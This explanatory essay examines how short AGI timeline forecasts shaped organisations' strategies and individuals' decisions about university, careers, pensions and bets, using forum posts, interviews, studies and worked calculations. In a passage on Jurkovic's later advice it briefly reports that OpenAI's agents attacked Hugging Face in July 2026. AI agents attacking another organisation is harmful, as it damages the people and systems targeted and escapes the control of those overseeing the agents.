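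*Enough about AI timelines* suggests avoiding the dispute by choosing work that helps on any timeline, such as campaigning for a pause. Groups that did this wouldn't have to change strategy whenever a new model came out. Timelines would still matter somewhat, because a group that expects AGI in a year should campaign differently from one that expects it in twenty years.

### Did short timelines cause these changes?

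The organisations' own documents give several reasons for the changes besides the date.

| Decision | How soon they thought AI might arrive | Another reason they gave |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's team, July 2023 | Superintelligence could come "this decade" | Researchers could now test many ideas on existing models |
| MIRI's new strategy, announced in 2024 | A median of 9 years until AGI, in an autumn 2023 poll of most of its researchers | The public and politicians were taking the risk more seriously |
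| Hobbhahn's plan, January 2025 | A median of 2027 for AI that could replace a top AI researcher | People could still read much of the reasoning of current models |
| 80,000 Hours' new focus, March 2025 | AGI plausible by 2030 | Governments hadn't yet settled the laws for AI |

The deadline clearly mattered for Hobbhahn, who says he gave fundamental research lower priority because of it. The evidence is weaker for MIRI, because the poll's median of nine years from 2023 gives 2032, and MIRI had begun to cut its research three years before the poll. MIRI has also changed strategy about every five years since its founding in 2000, when it aimed to build smarter-than-human AI as quickly as possible.

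Public attention probably had a large effect on MIRI. Yudkowsky's 2023 article calling for a worldwide halt was the most-read page on TIME's website for a week. Later that year, the leader of the US Senate opened a forum by asking attendees how likely they thought AI was to cause a catastrophe. Bourgon wrote that MIRI had lost hope in a technical solution and gained some in a political one. A change in timelines alone would have given MIRI much less reason to expect governments to listen.

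Money doesn't explain MIRI's decision well. MIRI spent between $5.4 million and $7.7 million a year from 2019 to 2023, and expected to spend $5.6 million in 2024, according to MIRI (2024). It didn't know whether the funders of its research would also fund campaigning. It still aimed to hold at least two years' expenses in reserve, so it wasn't spending as if it would need no money after 2027.

Researchers would have moved towards experiments as models improved, even if everyone had expected AGI in 2060. In 2015 nobody could study how a language model hides its intentions, because no model was capable enough. But better models alone don't explain why someone would choose a six-month project over a six-year one on the same system. A preference for quick results is therefore better evidence that a researcher was influenced by the belief that AGI is near than an interest in current models is.

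These cases are also a biased sample, because an organisation that keeps its old strategy has little reason to announce it. MIRI's budget would be only 2% or 3% of the $200 million to $300 million the field spends each year, so its change of direction is weak evidence of a wider shift. Researchers could measure that shift by sorting grants and fellowship projects since 2020 by year, topic and planned length, then asking the people who ran them when they expected AGI. If those who expected it after 2040 had moved to short projects as quickly as those who expected it by 2028, belief in early AGI would not be the main cause.

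## How individuals changed careers, study and saving

The evidence on how individuals have responded to short timelines comes mostly from interviews, blogs and forum posts. Alice Blair enrolled at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) in 2023 and left before finishing her degree, which would normally have taken until 2027. "I was concerned I might not be alive to graduate because of AGI," she told Forbes in 2025, according to Landymore's *MIT Student Drops Out Because She Says AGI Will Kill Everyone*. She took a job as a technical writer at the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, and said she had no plans to go back. In April 2026 she was still writing newsletters about AI safety.

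A personal blog post, *Uncertainty mapping March 2025* (2025), describes a less dramatic change. Its writer had been working towards a career that needed three or four more years of preparation. Over the winter, they read an essay forecasting AGI within three years and decided the preparation might finish too late. They stopped relying on that one career and spent more time on music, going out and eating with friends.

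In a forum discussion, *How have shorter AI timelines been affecting you*, one person said their AI timeline had shortened by about 20 years within a few months. They compared the experience to a terminal diagnosis and found that antidepressants helped. They moved their career to AI, donated only to work on reducing existential risks, spent more freely and threw more parties, but still saved for retirement. A parent in the same discussion had opted out of workplace pensions and, in 2020, had put off having a second child indefinitely, although both partners badly wanted one. Another couple with the same forecast could decide to have a child sooner.

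Some people begin long training despite believing that AI is dangerous. In *How do AI timelines affect how you live your life?*, a recently graduated doctor in India recalled that they already knew about the risk of an AI catastrophe when they entered medical school.

These cases can't show how common such choices are, because journalists look for striking stories and people who changed nothing have less reason to answer a forum question about how they changed. It's also hard to tell what caused the changes. Landymore notes that many students were leaving university at the time to join AI start-ups, so a student who left for a job in AI had reasons besides fear. The blog post is better evidence of cause, because its writer names both the essay and the plan it affected, but people don't always know their own motives.

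### People who don't save for retirement

Wong (2025) reported in The Atlantic article *The AI Doomers Are Getting Doomier* that some AI safety researchers say they have stopped saving for old age. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute repeated this in an October 2026 interview covered by International Business Times UK in *AI Safety Leader Halts Retirement Savings, Fearing Technology Could Wipe Out Humanity* (2026). He said AI had a better than even chance of causing human extinction within ten years.

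Soares said he hadn't paid into his 401(k), an American workplace pension, for a decade. The headline makes the decision sound recent, but he stopped in about 2016, long before anyone in his field was debating whether AGI would arrive by 2027. The 401(k) was also from his old job at Google. His case is evidence that someone can act on a fear of AI for ten years, but not that the recent forecasts changed his behavior.

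Whether his choice follows from his belief depends on what he expects after those ten years. Someone who invests $1 at 30 and earns 5% a year after inflation has about $5.50 at 65. If there's a 50% chance that everyone dies in the next decade and little danger afterwards, the expected value is about $2.80, so saving could still make sense. If each later decade is just as dangerous, the chance of reaching 65 is about 9%, and the expected value is only 49 cents.

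Elon Musk reached the same conclusion as Soares, but from the opposite expectation. On 29 October 2026 he wrote that saving for the distant future was "pointless" because superintelligence would bring abundance, according to Money Talks News' *Elon Musk Says Saving for the Distant Future Is ‘Pointless’*. If a survey found that people who expect AGI save less, it would therefore also need to ask whether they expect to die or to become rich.

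A researcher with no pension isn't unusual. Money Talks News cites a Federal Reserve survey in which only 35% of non-retired Americans thought their retirement saving was on track in 2025. Most of the rest had presumably fallen behind for reasons unrelated to AI. One forum discussion is titled *No one in my org puts money in their pension*, but it's impossible to tell how much expectations about AI contributed without knowing how many of the staff would otherwise have saved.

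### Fear for a job and belief in a date

Many people who worry about AI worry about their work. In *Musings on the AI Apocalypse* (2025), a programmer recalls asking his wife in March 2025 what they should do if his skills became economically worthless in two to five years. He had just tried a coding tool that could carry out tasks on its own. His fear could come true much more easily than a forecast of AGI for the same period, 2027 to 2030, because it requires AI to replace only programmers.

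Someone who expects to lose their job to AI has a good reason to save more and learn another trade, while someone who expects AI to cause extinction has a reason to do less of both. If half the people in a survey raised their saving by 4% of income because of AI and the other half cut theirs by 4%, the average would show no effect.

There is little direct evidence of these changes. The surveys described earlier recorded when AI researchers expect AGI to arrive, but didn't track what they then did with their money or careers. Nikola Jurkovic, a Harvard graduate who was active in the university's AI safety club, came closer to gathering people's responses in one place with *Orienting to 3 year AGI timelines* (2024), the essay that the blogger had read. He drew on workshops with around 50 participants, but he collected their advice and didn't record whether they followed it.

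A good survey would ask people for the probability of AGI by a named year, the separate probability that they will lose their jobs, and their recent decisions, with dates. An experiment could go further by showing half of its participants a forecast such as Kokotajlo's and the other half a sceptical one, then comparing their pension contributions and course enrolments a year later. Comparing their stated intentions would be much weaker evidence, since people can easily say they will leave university without doing so.

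### How people respond to other shortened horizons

Researchers have better evidence about people who face a shorter future for other reasons. Each child of a parent with Huntington's disease has a 50% chance of inheriting the mutation that causes it. The disease usually begins in middle age, gradually impairs movement and thinking, and is fatal. In *Limited Life Expectancy, Human Capital and Health Investments*, Oster, Shoulson and Dorsey (2013) compared people who had started with the same risk and later learned whether they carried the mutation. Carriers completed less education and less job training. The researchers estimated that a response of this size could explain about 10% of the differences between countries in college enrolment.

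Because inheritance is a 50/50 chance, this evidence is much closer to an experiment than a forum thread is. But some people learned their status from early symptoms, which can themselves make studying harder. Others chose to take a genetic test, and people who want to know their status may differ from those who don't.

The finding makes it plausible that a student who truly expects AGI to end her career in 2028 will study less, but it doesn't show how much less. The mutation is almost certain to cause the disease in a carrier who lives long enough, while experts' estimates of when AGI will arrive differ by decades. A carrier also knows that the rest of the world will go on, so money left to a child keeps its value. And for someone who wants to work on AI safety, expecting AGI soon can be a reason to learn certain skills faster.

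In *Saving and the Fear of Nuclear War* (1986), the economist Joel Slemrod found that Americans tended to save less when the threat of nuclear war was greater. Like AGI, nuclear war would affect everyone at once. Slemrod measured the threat partly with the Doomsday Clock, on which the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists shows how close it thinks the world is to catastrophe. The clock stood at two minutes to midnight in 1953, twelve in 1963 and three in 1984.

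This study is a closer parallel, but its design is much weaker. The Bulletin moved the clock only 11 times between 1947 and 1984, and saving also depends on inflation, taxes, pensions and the age of the population, so a few coincidences could produce the pattern. The clock also reflects the judgement of a small group, which most savers may not have shared. Belief in AGI by 2028 is probably even less widespread than fear of nuclear war was in 1984, so any effect on national saving would be harder to find.

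Deadlines can also distort choices when nobody's life is at stake. *The Mere Urgency Effect* (Zhu, Yang and Hsee, 2018) reports five experiments in which people chose between tasks. Some were more likely to pick the lower-paying task when it seemed about to expire, even though they had time to do either and the higher-paying one was no harder.

Someone choosing a career after reading that 2027 is the last chance could make the same mistake, for instance by taking a poorly matched job that starts on Monday over a better one that starts in six months. But those experiments used small tasks with small rewards, and people may think harder about leaving a degree. The researchers also designed the tasks so that the deadline was not a good reason to choose the urgent one, whereas a real AGI deadline might be.

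### Advice to hurry

Jurkovic's 2024 essay assumed a median arrival date of the end of 2027 for AGI, which he defined as AI able to do 95% of the remote work that existed in 2022. He told readers to "Speedrun everything", meaning that anyone planning to do one thing in order to do another later should consider trying the later thing immediately. For example, he suggested that someone planning to spend a year at an unrelated machine-learning company to earn the credentials for a job at a leading AI company should consider applying to the AI company now.

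He advised making a plan for each year and leaving out anything AI could do after AGI. He also advised researchers outside the AI companies to multiply a project's importance by the chance that someone inside would use it. A project with an importance of 10 and a 5% chance of adoption scores 0.5, while one with an importance of 2 and a 50% chance scores 1. He thought outsiders without money, status or connections wouldn't have much influence on what happened.

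He expected the US government to take closer control of AI research and require security clearances, so he told people to avoid drugs, debt and unnecessary foreign contacts. He also warned against working many more hours than before, because people who burned out in 2026 would not be able to help in 2027. He thought three years was long enough that people needed about the same healthy habits as they would over ten.

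In a later post, written after OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026, Jurkovic's horizon was even shorter. He thought the median date for superintelligence might be early 2028 if nobody intervened. He advised most non-technical people working on AI safety to switch to efforts that could pause AI development or slow it greatly within 6 to 12 months. He suggested persuading the AI companies directly, lobbying the California government, or lobbying in Washington if an incident about ten times as severe as the Hugging Face attack occurred.

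That advice might suit an experienced lobbyist, but a newcomer who needs three months to find a job would use up a quarter to a half of the available time. The advice also relies on companies or politicians changing course very quickly. If they don't, the people who switched will have given up slower projects for little benefit.

80,000 Hours also encourages people to move early. Besides Rodriguez's call to switch to AI safety now, it offers a primer on why AGI could be here soon and a guide to reducing AI risk through a career. Wiblin pointed his audience to the primer and the guide in July 2026. People who don't want to work in AI safety get less help. *What to Do If You Take AGI Seriously* (2026), an essay by someone trying to plan a career, criticizes existing advice as shallow, soon out of date, or meant for the few people who could get a job at a leading AI company.

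### The case for finishing a degree and keeping a pension

In the 2025 interview with Forbes, Jurkovic argued that "every year spent in college is one year subtracted from your short career" if AI is about to automate that career. He estimated that AGI was perhaps four years away and full automation of the economy perhaps five or six. Gary Marcus told Forbes that AGI within five years was "extremely unlikely".

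A student who doesn't know which forecast is right can work out how useful her degree would have to be to make up for the working years it takes. Suppose she has three years of study left. If automation ends her career 5.5 years from now, she can work for 5.5 years if she leaves now or 2.5 if she graduates. If she could instead work for the next 30 years, graduating would reduce that to 27.

| Chance of early automation | Expected working years if she leaves | If she graduates | How much more the degree must add to each year |
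|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 30.0 | 27.0 | 11% |
| 40% | 20.2 | 17.2 | 17% |
| 80% | 10.4 | 7.4 | 41% |
| 100% | 5.5 | 2.5 | 120% |

With a 40% chance of early automation, the degree has to make her only 17% more productive or better paid to be worth finishing, a modest benefit for many degrees. Even at 80%, it could be worth finishing. Jurkovic's argument is strong only for someone who is nearly certain about the date, or who has a specific job in mind where the next three years matter far more than later ones. This calculation leaves out tuition fees and whatever she enjoys about university.

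AI has improved fastest at work that a computer can check, such as coding. Students' skills in messy work, where success is hard to judge, will therefore probably keep their value longer. So will knowledge that isn't tied to one AI tool, since the tool may be obsolete by the time they graduate.

The effect of pausing saving depends largely on how long the pause lasts. Suppose someone plans to save $5,000 a year for 35 years and earns 5% a year after inflation.

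| Pause at the start | Savings after 35 years | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| None | $452,000 | – |
| 2 years | $400,000 | 11% |
| 5 years | $332,000 | 26% |
| 10 years | $239,000 | 47% |

Most people could recover from the mistake of pausing their saving for two years to see what happens by the end of 2028. But the expected date may keep moving. A commenter on *The case for AGI by 2030* recalled that in nearly every year from 2015 to 2025, Musk had predicted fully self-driving cars within about a year. Anyone who had paused saving after each prediction would now be in the last row of the table.

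Savers can also keep some of their money accessible. In the discussion about the organisation without pensions, one person explained that Americans can often withdraw their own contributions to a Roth account, which they fund from taxed income, without paying more tax. Savers with such an account have money for a sudden change of career and still have a pension if AGI doesn't come. A comment on *How much money should we be saving for retirement* mentions people who suggest saving more than usual if AGI is near, because share prices don't yet reflect it and the owners of AI and chip companies could become much richer.

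The Straits Times column *AI may be useful, but you still need to save for retirement* considers several outcomes and recommends saving in nearly all of them. If AI cures cancer, people will live longer and have more years to pay for. If AI disappoints, the stock market could fall for years and the government would have less to spend on pensions. The columnist accepts that saving is pointless if AI kills everyone, but says this shouldn't determine anyone's retirement plan. That's good advice for a reader who gives extinction a 2% chance, but it doesn't answer Soares, who puts the chance above 50%.

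Cheaper goods wouldn't necessarily let people save less. Gulf News' *If AI makes us richer, can you afford to save less?* describes a worker whose monthly bills fall by 100 dirhams because of AI, but whose pay falls by 400 because the employer needs fewer shifts. The worker is 300 dirhams a month worse off even though the economy has become more productive. People also have to decide how much to save while they are still earning, before they know how AI will affect rents, care and wages.

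### Do people who act normally believe it?

In February 2025, CyrilB asked in *Are you living in accordance with your stated AI timelines?* whether people who thought AI might soon kill them were living as if they believed it. Nithin Ravi, who tried to take a near AGI date into account when deciding how to help others, replied by asking what that would look like. Zvi Mowshowitz's newsletter summarized the charge in November 2026 as "If you fully believed that, you would act differently."

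Hardly anyone is certain that AGI will arrive by 2027 or 2028, and a believer who has thought carefully about the probabilities can behave much like a sceptic. Christiano gives a one-third chance of superintelligence within a year, which leaves a two-thirds chance of needing a job and a pension the year after. Much of what a person would do in a last normal year, such as seeing friends and looking after their health, is also what sensible people do anyway.

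Some believers, however, admit to a gap between their views and how they live. One forum user suggested that people might want to put more weight on their health, money and power, in case their position at a crucial moment in AI's development mattered for a very long time. The user added that they weren't living that way themselves.

People who face a well-understood danger behave the same way. In a second 2013 paper, *Optimal Expectations and Limited Medical Testing*, Oster, Shoulson and Dorsey found that few people at risk of Huntington's disease took the genetic test. Those who hadn't taken it made decisions, such as when to retire, as if they didn't have the disease, while people with a confirmed diagnosis behaved quite differently. The untested people weren't lying about their family history, yet they planned for a normal old age despite up to a 50% chance of a fatal illness. Living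 normally is therefore poor evidence that someone is insincere about AGI.

Critics often propose bets as a better test of belief. One commenter offered Jurkovic a bet on whether superintelligence would arrive by the middle of 2029, his median at the time. He declined because he doubted that he could rely on being alive, on money keeping its value or on anyone honouring the agreement. The commenter then proposed a $10,000 bet and extended the deadline by six months. If Jurkovic had put the chance of superintelligence by then at 55%, he could have expected to win and still had reason to refuse, because he would have come out ahead on average only if a dollar after superintelligence was worth at least 82 cents to him (0.45 divided by 0.55).

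*Betting on AI risk* replies that people who expect an AI catastrophe can collect on their bets before it happens. If they persuade others that the danger is real, those people will act on it, prices will move, and anyone who bet early can take the profit. As with bets against long-term bonds, this works only if investors change their minds in time.

People who borrow because they expect AGI soon get the money first, so they don't have to collect it later. But they still have to repay the loan if AGI doesn't arrive, and Jurkovic advised AI safety workers to stay out of debt in case they needed a security clearance.

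Dramatic sacrifices are also hard to interpret. Jacob Coxon, who quit Anthropic in September 2026 warning that AI could kill everyone, later pledged to donate his equity, according to Mowshowitz's newsletter. That could be a large sacrifice if the shares keep their value, but it is a smaller one if he expects money to become meaningless soon.

It is fair to accuse people of inconsistency if they claim to be nearly certain of AGI by 2028 and then commit to five years of training that will be useful only after it arrives. However, the inconsistency is evidence about their confidence and has no bearing on when AGI will arrive.

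### What people did when the dates moved

Many people who follow AI lengthened their timelines during 2025. Malcolm Murray, one of the writers of the *International AI Safety Report*, said they did so because they had realised how uneven AI's performance was, according to the Romanian article *Expertul în AI care a făcut o previziune sumbră* (HotNews.ro, 2026). The article also repeated the mistaken comparison between the Kokotajlo team's old most likely year and its new median. Someone who delayed a career change because of such reports would have been responding partly to a statistical mistake.

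People already working on AI safety mostly kept going. *The Doomers Feel Undeterred* describes how leading figures in the field reacted after many users found GPT-5 disappointing in August 2025. They saw the talk of an AI bubble as a temporary setback and still wanted stronger regulation. Blair was still writing her newsletters in spring 2026. There don't seem to be any public accounts of students who left university because of AGI and returned when the predicted dates for it moved later, though anyone who did return would have little reason to tell a journalist.

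Jurkovic recorded changes to his AGI forecast at the top of his essay, *Orienting to 3 year AGI timelines*. On 12 February 2026 he moved his median to the end of 2029, because his predictions for 2025 had been somewhat too high and AI had affected the real world less than he expected. On 17 November he moved it back to about the end of 2027, assuming no deliberate slowdown, mainly because of METR's study of Anthropic.

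These revisions came too quickly for anyone in a long training programme to follow. The blogger who had read the essay needed three or four years of preparation from March 2025, and so would have finished between March 2028 and March 2029. That was too late for Jurkovic's original date, early enough for the date he gave in February 2026, and too late for the one he gave in November. A reader who acted on every revision would have dropped the plan, resumed it and dropped it again within 20 months.

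A comment on *Enough about AI timelines* says that people plan too much around a median year and too little around the whole range of dates. Suppose the blogger's estimate of the chance that AGI would arrive before the preparation was finished went from 60% to 40% and back to 60%. If AGI would make the career worthless, the career has to be 2.5 times as good as the alternative to be worth preparing for at 60%, and about 1.7 times as good at 40%. A career three times as good would have been worth preparing for at all three points, and one 1.5 times as good at none of them.
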